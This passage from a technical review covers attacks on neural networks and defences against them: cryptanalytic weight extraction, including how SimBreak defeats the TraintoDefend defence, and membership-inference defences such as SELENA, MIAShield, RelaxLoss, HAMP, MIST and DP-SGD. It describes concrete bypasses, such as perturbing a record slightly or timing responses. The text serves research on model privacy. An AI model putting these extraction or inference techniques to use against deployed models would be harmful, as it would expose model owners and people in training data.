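Aysu said in NC State's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* (2025) that the attack "essentially doesn't have a path forward", but that people would eventually find a way around the defence. Wu and colleagues did so a year later by checking which step of the attack was failing.

They first asked whether similar neurons really switch together. Suppose the thief starts at a point $x$ on one neuron's boundary and moves a distance $\varepsilon$ forwards and backwards in direction $d$. In the first layer, this also crosses neuron $j$'s boundary only if

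$$|w_j \cdot x + b_j| < \varepsilon\, |w_j \cdot d|$$

Unless $x$ is exactly on both boundaries, a small enough step crosses only one, however similar the weights are. In the two-neuron example, a thief at $x_2 = 0.5$ would have to move more than 0.05 to cross B's boundary as well as A's, but the original attack uses steps of about 0.00001.

Wu and colleagues then counted double crossings in six MNIST networks that Kurian and Aysu had released. They tried 1,571 directions at each boundary point the attack found. The table shows how many probes switched at least two first-layer neurons.

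| Hidden layers | Probes at each step size | Step of 0.00003 or less | Step of 0.0001 | Step of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 neurons | 116,254 | 0 | 0 | 715 |
| 2 of 16 neurons | 293,777 | 0 | 0 | 502 |
| 3 of 16 neurons | 301,632 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 8 of 16 neurons | 274,925 | 0 | 0 | 138 |
| 2 of 32 neurons | 301,632 | 0 | 15 | 4,436 |
| 2 of 64 neurons | 301,632 | 0 | 0 | 10,385 |

The attack was therefore measuring individual neurons correctly but made errors when grouping the results. To compare two signatures, the original attack divides each by one of its weights and counts how many of the ratios agree. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, ten matches are enough, even if the other 774 ratios differ, so similar neurons easily pass this test. The attack then merges all signatures connected by a chain of matches, so one false match can join two neurons' groups. Wu and colleagues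 found no false matches in undefended networks, but they found between 83 and 50,074 in four defended networks, involving every neuron in the protected layer.

SimBreak replaces the count with a comparison of all the weights. For two measurements with weights $\hat w_p$ and $\hat w_q$ and biases $\hat b_p$ and $\hat b_q$, it finds the scale $s$ that brings $s\hat w_q$ closest to $\hat w_p$. It then calculates how much the weights and biases still differ:

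$$D_{\text{weights}} = \frac{\|\hat w_p - s\hat w_q\|}{\|\hat w_p\|}, \qquad D_{\text{bias}} = \frac{|\hat b_p - s\hat b_q|}{|\hat b_p| + |s\hat b_q|}$$

The two measurements go in the same group only if their weights and biases both differ by less than set thresholds. For neurons A and B in the example, the weights differ by 0.8% and the biases by 4.6%. The bias test is especially useful here because it can separate neurons whose boundaries are parallel or nearly parallel.

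The attack recovered none of the first-layer signatures in the six protected networks with the old grouping rule, but recovered all of them with SimBreak, with a relative error of at most about two parts in ten million. It needed only about 27 boundary points for the narrowest network and 200 for the widest. Wu and colleagues did not change the defended models, so the information needed to recover the signatures was already available to an attacker.

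### Small networks and full outputs

Wu and colleagues report recovering only the first-layer signatures of a protected network, not the signs or a complete copy. Foerster and colleagues' results suggest that similar neurons could still make the signs harder to recover, although newer methods may be less affected. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) combined two sign-recovery methods to avoid relying on uncertain neurons. They recovered almost all the weights of undefended networks with eight layers of eight neurons, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

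Rounding the victim's outputs, which requires no retraining, might make TraintoDefend more effective. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* that rounding to 32 bits stopped the original attack in all nine runs. They then adapted the attack to take much longer steps, and it worked in all six runs on small networks with 20-bit or finer rounding. But longer steps are more likely to cross several boundaries at once, and TraintoDefend relies on such crossings. Wu and colleagues did not test this combination because they excluded altered outputs.

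SimBreak also needs the network's full numerical output. Like earlier attacks, it assumes that the thief knows the architecture and can send any input, including ones that look nothing like a real image. Returning only hard labels makes recovery harder but no longer rules it out. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recovered undefended networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons from labels alone in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The recovered networks gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of random inputs. This figure does not measure how often they would agree on the images of digits that a user would give them.

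Low numerical precision also makes exact recovery harder. Most of these attacks assume that the victim model calculates with 64-bit numbers, but many deployed models use 32 or 16 bits. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, improved signature recovery at lower precision, most clearly at 32 bits, by using all of a network's outputs instead of one. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, say that existing query-based attacks do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks (a common type of image classifier) they studied. The more immediate threat to the owner of such a model is a thief who trains a copy on its answers, which TraintoDefend was not designed to stop.

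## How does ensemble self-distillation hide who was in the training data?

Membership inference works because a model behaves differently on its training records than on new ones. Ensemble self-distillation reduces this difference by changing the labels the model learns from. The developer trains several sub-models on different parts of the data, labels each training record using only sub-models that never saw it, and trains a final model on those labels. In its creators' tests, the best-known method of this kind, SELENA, reduced attackers' advantage over guessing to between a quarter and a third of its original size and lowered accuracy by at most 3.9 percentage points. However, training on a single processor took at least about 17 times as long, and the final model can still reveal something about the labels it learned from.

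### Asking only the sub-models that never saw the record

Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, introduced SELENA, a defence with two stages. The first stage, Split-AI, trains $K$ sub-models with the same architecture. For each training record $x$, the developer picks $L$ sub-models at random, excludes $x$ from their training data and stores the list of these sub-models as $N(x)$.

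When a query arrives, Split-AI checks whether it exactly matches a training record. If it does, the sub-models on that record's list answer, and Split-AI returns the average of their probabilities. If it does not, Split-AI picks a training record $x'$ at random and uses the list for $x'$ instead:

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i \in N(x)} F_i(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a training record} \\ \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i \in N(x')} F_i(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

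Here $F_i$ is sub-model $i$. Either way, no sub-model that trained on $x$ helps to answer a query about $x$.

The main experiments used $K = 25$ sub-models and excluded each record from the training data of $L = 10$ of them, so each record was used to train the other 15. Each sub-model trains on 60% of the data on average, or about 30,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100. Splitting the same images into 25 separate parts would give each sub-model only 2,000.

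To see why the choice of sub-models matters, suppose a sub-model gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on records it trained on and 0.70 on similar records it didn't train on.

| Query | Sub-models that answer | Average probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| New record | 10, none trained on it | 0.70 |
| Training record, Split-AI | 10, none trained on it | 0.70 |
| Training record, ordinary ensemble | All 25, of which 15 trained on it | 0.87 |

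An ordinary ensemble still reveals which records were in the training data, although less clearly than a single model would. Tang and colleagues (2021), in a longer first version of the paper, tested this by averaging all 25 sub-models for every query. The best attack on this ensemble was right 62.0% to 69.2% of the time on three datasets, compared with 50.3% to 50.8% against Split-AI. The test used equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

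### What the proof covers

Tang and colleagues prove that some attacks on Split-AI can do no better than guessing, and are right exactly half the time. They describe the attack as a game in which the attacker chooses $2n$ records and the developer trains Split-AI on $n$ of them, picked at random. The attacker then receives one of the $2n$ records, together with Split-AI's answer to it, and guesses whether the record was in the training data.

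The proof compares the sub-models that answer when $x$ is a member with those that answer when it is not. If $x$ is a member, the ten sub-models that answer were trained on random parts of the other $n-1$ training records. If $x$ is not a member, the ten sub-models on the list for $x'$ answer. These were not trained on $x'$, so they were also trained on random parts of $n-1$ records, none of which is $x$. The answer therefore has the same probability distribution in both cases, and no analysis of it can reveal whether $x$ is a member. Split-AI uses a real record's list because ten freely drawn sub-models would have been trained on random parts of all $n$ records, a tiny difference that would make the proof inexact.

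The result holds however much computation the attacker has, even if the attacker picks the record that is easiest to expose. But it covers only one query, which must be the exact record.

### How an attacker gets around Split-AI

The simplest way around the proof is to change the record slightly. If the attacker flips one feature, or changes one pixel by one level, the query no longer matches anything in the training data, so Split-AI treats it as new and uses a random record's list. On average, six of the ten sub-models on that list were trained on the original record, and they give almost the same output for the altered version. In the invented example, the average probability would rise from 0.70 to 0.87, the same as for an ordinary ensemble. The chance that none of the ten was trained on the original record is about 1 in 3.3 million.

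This attack worked well in the 2021 tests. On CIFAR-100, Split-AI classified 77.9% of its exact training images correctly but 99.6% of the slightly altered versions. The attack's accuracy rose from 50.8% to 66.0% on that dataset and reached 60.8% and 64.1% on the other two.

An attacker can also send the same record twice. Split-AI always gives the same answer for a training record because the record's list is fixed, whereas a new record gets a different random list each time. Two different answers therefore show that the record was not in the training data. A provider could prevent this by storing its answers, as BDPL does, but that would not stop the attack with altered records.

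Split-AI is also inconvenient to run. The provider has to search the training data and compute ten predictions for every query, and has to keep the training records and all 25 sub-models available.

### Distilling the ensemble into one model

The second stage of SELENA solves these problems by keeping Split-AI away from users. The developer queries Split-AI once with each exact training record, which is the case the proof covers. The developer then trains a new model, the student, on the same records, using Split-AI's answers as soft labels. The developer deploys only the student and can delete the sub-models and the soft labels.

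The student trains on every private record, but the label it learns for each record is one that a model would give without having seen that record. In the invented example, a student that fits its training data perfectly would give the record's true class a probability of 0.70, as it would for a new record. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, an undefended model classified 99.98% of its training records and 83.2% of new ones correctly. SELENA's student classified 82.7% and 79.3% correctly, so the gap between training and new records shrank from 16.8 percentage points to 3.4.

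The student has no list of training records to check, so a slightly altered record does not make it switch to different sub-models. It also gives the same answer each time it sees the same record, and each answer takes one prediction. When Tang and colleagues repeated the altered-record attack on the student, the attack's accuracy was between 53.1% and 55.0%, no higher than with exact records.

The proof carries over to the student only in part. Suppose that, for all but a share $\beta$ of the records, the student's answer has nearly the same probability distribution as Split-AI's, with a total variation distance below $\alpha$. (This distance is the most that the probability of any outcome can differ between the two.) Then an attacker who makes one query with the exact record succeeds with probability at most

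$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha + \beta$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.03 and $\beta$ were 0.02, the limit would be 55%. Tang and colleagues call the assumption mild, but they do not report values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for their models, so the formula does not give a usable limit. The limit is also an average over records, so unlike the result for Split-AI, it does not protect the record that is easiest to expose.

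### Accuracy, attacks and training time

The experiments used three datasets. Purchase100 has 600 yes-or-no features about what each customer bought, and the model sorts customers into 100 purchasing styles. Texas100 has 6,170 features about hospital stays, and the model predicts which of 100 procedures a patient had. CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes. The attacker already knew half of the training records and tried to identify the rest.

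Tang and colleagues ran three kinds of attack. The first kind used the model's probabilities for the exact record. Label-only attacks sent many altered versions of a record and checked how often the label stayed correct, because it does so more often for training records. Adaptive attacks used knowledge of how SELENA works. The table gives the result of the most successful attack in each case. Adversarial regularisation trains the classifier jointly with a simulated membership attacker, and MemGuard adds noise to the finished model's probabilities without changing the top class.

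| Dataset | Defence | Accuracy on new records | Best attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | None | 83.2% | 67.3% |
| Purchase100 | MemGuard | 83.2% | 65.8% |
| Purchase100 | Adversarial regularisation | 78.5% | 57.4% |
| Purchase100 | SELENA | 79.3% | 54.3% |
| Texas100 | None | 52.3% | 66.0% |
| Texas100 | MemGuard | 52.3% | 64.7% |
| Texas100 | Adversarial regularisation | 45.6% | 60.5% |
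| Texas100 | SELENA | 52.6% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | MemGuard | 77.0% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial regularisation | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SELENA | 74.6% | 58.3% |

Attacks were least accurate against SELENA on all three datasets, and its models were more accurate than those trained with adversarial regularisation on each. The difference in attack accuracy was small on CIFAR-100, but only SELENA was tested against attacks designed for it. SELENA also did better than stopping training early. When an undefended CIFAR-100 model was stopped at 74.6% accuracy, the same as SELENA's, an attack on it reached 63.6% accuracy. The attack figures are balanced accuracies, which can hide serious harm to a few people, and later attacks have done better against SELENA.

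Most of the lost accuracy comes from the distillation stage. On Purchase100, a single sub-model was 77.9% accurate because it trained on less data, but averaging ten sub-models brought Split-AI up to 83.0%, almost the same as the undefended model. The student was 3.7 points less accurate than Split-AI. Mixing the true label back into each soft label with a weight of 20% recovered about two of those points while keeping the best attack at or below 56%.

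Raising $L$ also improves privacy but lowers accuracy. With 25 sub-models on Purchase100, raising $L$ from 5 to 15 lowered the student's accuracy from 79.8% to 77.3% and the accuracy of the best attack that used one exact query from 55.7% to 51.6%. Doubling the ensemble to 50 sub-models with $L = 20$ barely changed either figure.

The main drawback is the extra computation needed for training. Twenty-five sub-models that each use 60% of the data take as much computation as 15 ordinary training runs, and the student takes at least one more. On CIFAR-100, SELENA took 29.6 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.8 hours for the undefended model and 23.5 for adversarial regularisation. With enough GPUs to train all the sub-models at once, it took 3.0 hours. On the two tabular datasets, training on one GPU took more than 30 times as long as usual, but still only about six minutes.

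### Distilling on other people's data

An earlier defence, Distillation for Membership Privacy (DMP), keeps the private records away from the student. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed it in *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer* (2019). The developer first trains an unprotected teacher on the private data. The teacher then labels a separate set of reference records, which need no labels of their own, and the student trains only on those records and the teacher's soft labels.

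The student can still learn about private records indirectly, because they influence how the teacher labels everything else. DMP is meant to limit this by choosing or generating reference records that the teacher labels with near certainty. Removing one person from the private data would hardly change the teacher's output on these records, though it might change its output on borderline ones.

DMP needs only two training runs, far fewer than SELENA, but it also needs suitable reference data. A hospital may have no similar records that it can use freely, and Tang and colleagues designed SELENA for this situation. A model's labels on public data can also leak a lot about its training data when an attacker sees them directly. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) examined systems in which several organisations train together by sharing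 their models' predictions on a public dataset, and its membership inference attacks had high true-positive rates at low false-positive rates. DMP's student is less exposed because outsiders do not see the teacher's labels.

*Knowledge Cross-Distillation for Membership Privacy* (2021) proposes knowledge cross-distillation (KCD), which removes the need for reference data more simply than SELENA does. KCD splits the private data into parts and, for each part, trains a sub-model on all the others. Each sub-model labels the part it did not see, and a student model trains on the labelled data. With ten parts, each record's soft label comes from one sub-model trained on 90% of the data, whereas SELENA averages the outputs of ten sub-models trained on about 60% each. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) describes two more methods that distil using only the private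 training set, complementary knowledge distillation and a variant of it.

### Excluding a sub-model when the query arrives

*MIAShield* (Jarin and Eshete, 2023) answers queries with the ensemble itself instead of distilling it. It splits the training data into four or five separate parts and trains one sub-model on each, so only one sub-model trains on any given record. When a query arrives, the system looks for the sub-model that trained on it and leaves that one out of the vote. If it finds none, all the sub-models vote.

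This could fail in the same way as Split-AI if the system looked only for exact matches. Jarin and Eshete therefore compared several ways of finding the right sub-model. The most successful used perceptual hashing, which gives similar-looking images similar codes, so the system can recognise an image after a small change. Another trained a classifier to predict which sub-model's training data included the record. The least effective method was to leave out the most confident sub-model, because that is not always the one trained on the image.

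In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and medical images of colorectal tissue, every version of MIAShield except the confidence-based one reduced seven attacks to roughly the level of guessing, and accuracy fell by no more than 1%. However, splitting the training data among sub-models leaves each one with little to learn from. On CIFAR-100, the individual sub-models were only 25% to 27% accurate, or 35% to 38% when trained with additional shifted, rotated and zoomed versions of the images. The undefended model was an AlexNet, a design from 2012, so the small loss of accuracy may not carry over to better networks.

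Jarin and Eshete also considered an attacker who measures response times. Searching the stored codes takes longer when none of them match, so a slow response could reveal a non-member. They shuffled the codes and added random delays for members, which made the two groups' response times overlap. As attacks changed more pixels, they became slightly more effective on CIFAR-100 but remained much weaker than against the undefended model.

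MIAShield needs much less training than SELENA but more computation per query, since three to five sub-models must answer. The provider must also keep codes or other information derived from the training data on the server, which makes the method a poor choice for a model that runs on a customer's device. A member's answer comes from one fewer sub-model than a non-member's, so, unlike in Split-AI, the two answers do not have exactly the same distribution. Jarin and Eshete did not test MIAShield against SELENA.

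### Averaging weights to save training

*SEDMA* (Nakai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps SELENA's final student but produces its labels with less computation. It splits the data into seven separate parts and trains one sub-model on each, which together takes about as much computation as one ordinary training run. It then averages the weights of every possible group of three sub-models, a technique borrowed from federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. This produces 35 combined models, each based on three-sevenths of the data. For each part of the data, 20 of the 35 models were not trained on it and can label it.

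Nakai and colleagues expect that averaging the weights of separately trained sub-models will obscure what each one memorised about its own part of the data. Averaging can also produce an inaccurate model, because the same neuron may serve different functions in different networks. The researchers note that the combined models may need further training if their accuracy is too low.

They compared the methods on the same hardware. The table gives their CIFAR-100 results.

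| Defence | Training time | Accuracy on new images | Best attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 hours | 77.7% | 85.0% |
| KCD | 9.8 hours | 69.8% | 61.3% |
| SELENA | 30.4 hours | 74.4% | 59.3% |
| SEDMA | 12.2 hours | 74.3% | 57.9% |

SEDMA was as accurate as SELENA and took two-fifths of the time. On the two tabular datasets it took about a sixth of the time, although Nakai and colleagues write that it took a seventh on all three datasets. Seven small training runs for the sub-models and one run for the student should take about as long as two ordinary runs, but SEDMA took nearly as long as seven ordinary runs. Nakai and colleagues say it was slower than KCD because of its 35 combined models.

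The improvement in privacy is less certain. The 1.4-point difference between SELENA and SEDMA on CIFAR-100 is about equal to the standard error of SEDMA's result. On Purchase100 and Texas100, the best attacks reached 58.4% and 56.5% accuracy against SEDMA, less than a point below their accuracy against SELENA. None of the attacks was designed for SEDMA, so an attacker who trained a similar set of combined models might do better.

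Distillation also serves as a defence within federated learning. *A Unified Defense Framework Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a way of merging the participants' models that takes account of how much each one contributes.

### What the student's soft labels still reveal

SELENA's student may no longer be unusually confident about its training records, but it has still learned to output a particular soft label for each one. An attacker who can estimate that label can check whether the student's output matches it. Suppose a record's soft label was 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for three classes, and the attacker estimates it as 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10. The student probably trained on the record if it outputs 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and probably did not if it outputs 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. An attack that checks only for high confidence would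 miss this difference.

In the adaptive attacks on SELENA, the attacker trains a shadow Split-AI on the members they already know, uses it to estimate the soft label of the record in question, and compares the estimate with the student's output. On CIFAR-100, this raised the best attack's accuracy from 55.1% to 58.3%. On Purchase100 the gain was one percentage point, and on Texas100 the adaptive attack did slightly worse than a label-only attack. The estimates improve as the attacker learns more of the training data. On CIFAR-100, an attacker who knew 70% or more of the members did slightly better against SELENA than the best attack did against adversarial regularisation, though few real attackers would know that much.

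Split-AI misclassified about 17% of the Purchase100 training records, and the student trained on soft labels that included these mistakes. An unusual mistake could reveal more about membership than a correct answer, because a model that had not trained on the record would be less likely to make it.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose a hospital's training data contains two almost identical scans of the same patient. For each scan, Split-AI separately chooses ten sub-models that won't train on it and will later label it. On average, six of the ten chosen for the first scan will have trained on the second, so they will be nearly as confident about the first scan as if they had trained on it. The student learns this confidence, which may let an attacker detect that the patient was in the data.

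Tang and colleagues acknowledge that SELENA cannot guarantee privacy for some datasets that contain very similar records, but they expect such records to be rare. In CIFAR-100, they looked for training images that resembled a test image with a different label. Split-AI leaked noticeably only when the two images were very close, and just 6 of the 50,000 training images had a match at the closest distance they tested. Medical and shopping data often include several records from the same person, so CIFAR-100 may not be a good guide to them. A developer could reduce this leak by excluding all of one person's records from the same sub-models, so that the sub-models labelling one record were not trained on any of the others.

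## What do other training methods offer against membership inference?

Besides ensemble self-distillation, developers can defend against membership inference by changing the training objective or the training steps. Adversarial regularisation penalises a classifier when a simulated attacker recognises its training records. RelaxLoss, HAMP and MIST keep the model from fitting those records too closely, with little or no loss of accuracy in the papers that introduced them. DP-SGD limits how much any single record can influence the model, and it is the only one of these methods with a guarantee that holds against every attack. The guarantee is weak unless its privacy parameter, ε, is small, and training with a small ε usually makes models much less accurate.

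### Training against a simulated membership attacker

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, train a classifier $f$ together with an attacker $h$. The attacker is a second network that sees a record $x$, its label $y$ and the classifier's probabilities $f(x)$, and estimates the probability that the record is a member. The objective is

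$$\min_f \Big( L_D(f) + \lambda \max_h G(f,h) \Big)$$

$$G(f,h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log h(x,y,f(x))\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D'}\big[\log\big(1-h(x,y,f(x))\big)\big]$$

$L_D$ is the ordinary loss on the training set $D$, and $D'$ is a reference set of similar records that the classifier does not train on. The gain $G$ is high when the attacker assigns high membership probabilities to members and low ones to non-members. Training alternates between several steps that improve the attacker and one step that lowers both the classifier's loss and the attacker's gain.

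Adversarial regularisation has the same min-max form as adversarial training, but its inner search adjusts the attacker's weights instead of the inputs.

The best possible attacker compares how often the classifier gives a particular output for members and for non-members. If the two frequencies match for every output, the attacker can only give each example a 50% chance of being a member. Nasr and colleagues argue that training converges to this point, but they assume that the classifier and attacker networks are flexible enough and that training finds the best attacker.

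Their own results suggest that it did not. The table gives their figures for Purchase100. The last column, calculated from their training and test accuracies, is the balanced accuracy of the crudest attack, which labels a record a member if the classifier predicts its class correctly.

| λ | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Reported attack accuracy | Crudest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
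| 0 (no defence) | 100% | 80.1% | 67.6% | 60% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 78.3% | 57.0% | 60% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 77.4% | 55.0% | 60% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 76.5% | 51.8% | 58% |
| 10 | 76.3% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 53% |

At λ = 3, the reported attack does little better than guessing, while the crude one is right 58% of the time. Part of the difference may arise because Nasr and colleagues averaged the probability that the attacker gave to the correct answer, which understates an attacker who is usually right but unsure. Tang and colleagues later measured 57.4% for this defence, close to the crude attack's figure. Chen, Yu and Fritz (2022) also found in *RelaxLoss* that adversarial regularisation worked against neural-network attackers like the simulated one but hardly at all against other kinds.

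Another drawback is the size of the reference set. The reported attack accuracy was 59.2% with 1,000 reference records, and reducing it to 51.6% took 20,000, as many as were in the training set. A developer with that many spare labelled records could train on them instead, which would reduce overfitting and probably raise the model's accuracy.

### Keeping the training loss above a target

Ordinary training pushes the loss on training records towards zero, but RelaxLoss sets a target $\alpha$ above zero. If the average loss on a batch is at or above the target, the model takes a normal training step. If it is below, the method alternates from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next between two other steps:

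$$\theta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \theta - \tau \nabla L & \text{if } L \ge \alpha \\ \theta + \tau \nabla L & \text{if } L < \alpha, \text{ even epochs} \\ \theta - \tau \nabla L_{\text{flat}} & \text{if } L < \alpha, \text{ odd epochs} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the step size. The second line raises the loss again. The third line trains the model on a flattened soft label, which keeps the true class's current probability and divides the rest equally among the other classes. Suppose the model gives the true class 0.40 and two others 0.55 and 0.05, so it predicts the wrong class. The flattened label is 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, which ranks the true class first without making the model more confident in it. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for the true class.

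Raising the loss also spreads out the losses of individual records, because records with a high loss tend to gain more in such a step. This makes a typical member's loss harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, a target of 1.0 lowered the AUC of a loss-threshold attack from 0.84 to 0.57. (AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing.)

Chen, Yu and Fritz also tested adaptive attackers, who trained shadow models with the same defence and settings.

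| Data and network | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, RelaxLoss | Best attack, no defence | Best adaptive attack, RelaxLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 70.5% | 73.8% | 87.3% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.7% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 33.2% | 35.1% | 92.6% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | 41.4% | 41.4% | 97.5% | 84.2% |
| Texas100 | 52.3% | 55.3% | 79.0% | 53.8% |
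| Purchase100 | 89.1% | 89.1% | 65.7% | 56.0% |

RelaxLoss never reduced accuracy in these tests, although the image classifiers were weak because they had only 12,000 training images. Protection varied much more. Non-adaptive attacks fell to about 50% in every row, but an adaptive attack reached 84.2% on the CIFAR-100 VGG network. The loss attack used one threshold for all records, so the tests did not cover attacks that correct for how hard each record is.

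### Training for less confident predictions

*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2023) proposes HAMP, a defence based on the idea that most membership attacks detect overconfidence in some form. Low loss is one sign of overconfidence, and the stable labels that label-only attacks look for are another.

The defence has three parts, two of which act during training. It replaces each hard label with a soft one, $y'$, that gives the true class a probability $p$ and each of the other $k-1$ classes $(1-p)/(k-1)$. The developer sets $p$ indirectly, by requiring the label's entropy to be at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the maximum. The training loss then rewards entropy in the model's own output:

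$$\min_\theta \; \mathrm{KL}\big(y' \,\|\, f_\theta(x)\big) - \alpha\, H\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

In HAMP, $\alpha$ is the weight on the entropy $H$. When a query arrives, the third part of HAMP also runs the model on a random input and returns that input's probabilities, rearranged to keep the class ranking from the model's answer to the query. If the model's answer is (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) and the random input gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the user receives (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).

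Chen and Pattabiraman tested the parts separately on Purchase100. The last column shows the true-positive rate of the best attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Parts used | Accuracy on new records | Members identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.85% | 14.37% |
| Soft labels | 81.75% | 4.76% |
| Entropy reward | 81.10% | 3.39% |
| Both training parts | 81.15% | 1.86% |
| Output replacement | 80.85% | 8.51% |
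| All three | 81.15% | 0.40% |

HAMP's training alone removes most of the membership leakage. Across five datasets, the full defence cut the attacks' average true-positive rate from 13.48% to 0.8% and lowered model accuracy by 0.46 percentage points. The attacks included the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which relies on shadow models that the attackers also trained with HAMP.

HAMP also remained effective when the attacker could tamper with the training data. Adding eight mislabelled copies of a target record makes the model react more strongly to the correctly labelled original. On CIFAR-10, this raised the attack's true-positive rate against an undefended model from 8.23% to 52.44%, but the rate against HAMP was 0.34%.

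Training on soft labels does not by itself protect a model. Label smoothing, a common way to improve accuracy, uses mildly softened labels, and on Texas100 it raised the attack's true-positive rate from 3.87% to 5.61%. HAMP's labels are much flatter, and they make the model's outputs flatter too. On Purchase100, the outputs had an average entropy of about 4.49 after training, close to the maximum of 4.61 for 100 classes. At that entropy, the top class gets only about 9% if the other 99 classes share the remainder equally. Users who need to know how sure the model is, such as doctors, therefore lose that information even before HAMP replaces the outputs.

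HAMP also leaves the model's predicted labels more accurate on training records than on new ones. On Location30, a dataset of places that people visited, the protected model was right on 78.2% of training records and 56.3% of new ones, so the crude attack described above would still have a balanced accuracy of 61%.

### Holding back only the unusual records

Making the model less confident about every record may be unnecessary. A model can usually recognise an ordinary picture of a cat without having trained on it, so training on the picture reveals little. *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the records most exposed to attack tend to be hard to learn, and that their exposure is largely settled early in training.

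MIST tries to hold back only such records. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2023), in *MIST*, repeat these steps in every epoch:

1. Split the training data into $C$ separate parts, usually two to four, and make $C$ copies of the current model.
2. Train each copy on its own part.
3. Adjust each copy so that its confidence on its own records moves towards the average confidence of the other copies.
4. Average the weights of the copies to get one model for the next epoch.

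For copy $c$, with weights $w_c$ and data $D_c$, the third step reduces the cross-difference loss

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \Big| F(x; w_c)_y - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{i\ne c} F(x;\theta_i)_y \Big|$$

where $F(x;w)_y$ is the probability of the true class and $\theta_i$ are the other copies' weights after the second step. Suppose a copy gives one of its records a probability of 0.98. If the others average 0.95, the difference is 0.03 and little changes. If they average 0.30, the difference is 0.68 and the copy has to give up much of its confidence.

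Like SELENA, MIST uses models trained on other data to estimate how a model would treat a record it hadn't seen. It needs only a few copies of the model and merges them in every epoch, so training took only 1.8 times as long as usual in a CIFAR-100 test. However, its estimate is less clean than SELENA's because, after the first epoch, all the copies start from weights that every record has influenced.

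For the image datasets, Li, Li and Ribeiro combined MIST with mixup, which trains on blends of two records. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best attack's average ratio of true positives to false positives fell from 128 to 17 on CIFAR-10 and from 369 to 30 on CIFAR-100, with accuracy losses below one percentage point. The share of CIFAR-100's members that the attack identified therefore fell from about 37% to 3%. The 37% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that only a few records are vulnerable, which it supports with a rate below 5%. On Purchase100, the ratio fell only from 6.5 to 4.1.

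### Limiting what any record can do

DP-SGD makes no attempt to find the vulnerable records. It limits every record's influence and hides what remains under noise. At each step, the developer draws a random batch, calculates the gradient $g_i$ for each record separately, shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, and adds random noise to the sum:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

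Here $\eta$ is the step size, $B$ the expected batch size and $\sigma$ the noise level. If $C = 1$, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to length 1, so no record can shift the sum by more than 1. With $\sigma = 4$, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 4.

The method satisfies differential privacy, which Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, define as follows. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

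$$\Pr[M(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(X') \in S] + \delta$$

With a small ε, adding or removing one record barely changes how likely training is to produce any given model. Developers normally set δ well below one divided by the number of records. The guarantee covers anything an attacker does with the finished model, including sending unlimited queries or reading its weights, whereas the proof for Split-AI covers a single query. The guarantee is for one record at a time, so a person with several records in the data gets weaker protection.

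Each training step causes some privacy loss, and the developer adds up the total with a method called an accountant. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) gives an example with $\sigma = 4$, batches of 1% of the data and δ = 0.00001. For the same model after 100 epochs, an older accounting method gives ε = 9.34, while the paper's method gives 1.26 because it proves a tighter bound.

### What epsilon allows an attacker

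Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, give the resulting limit on membership inference:

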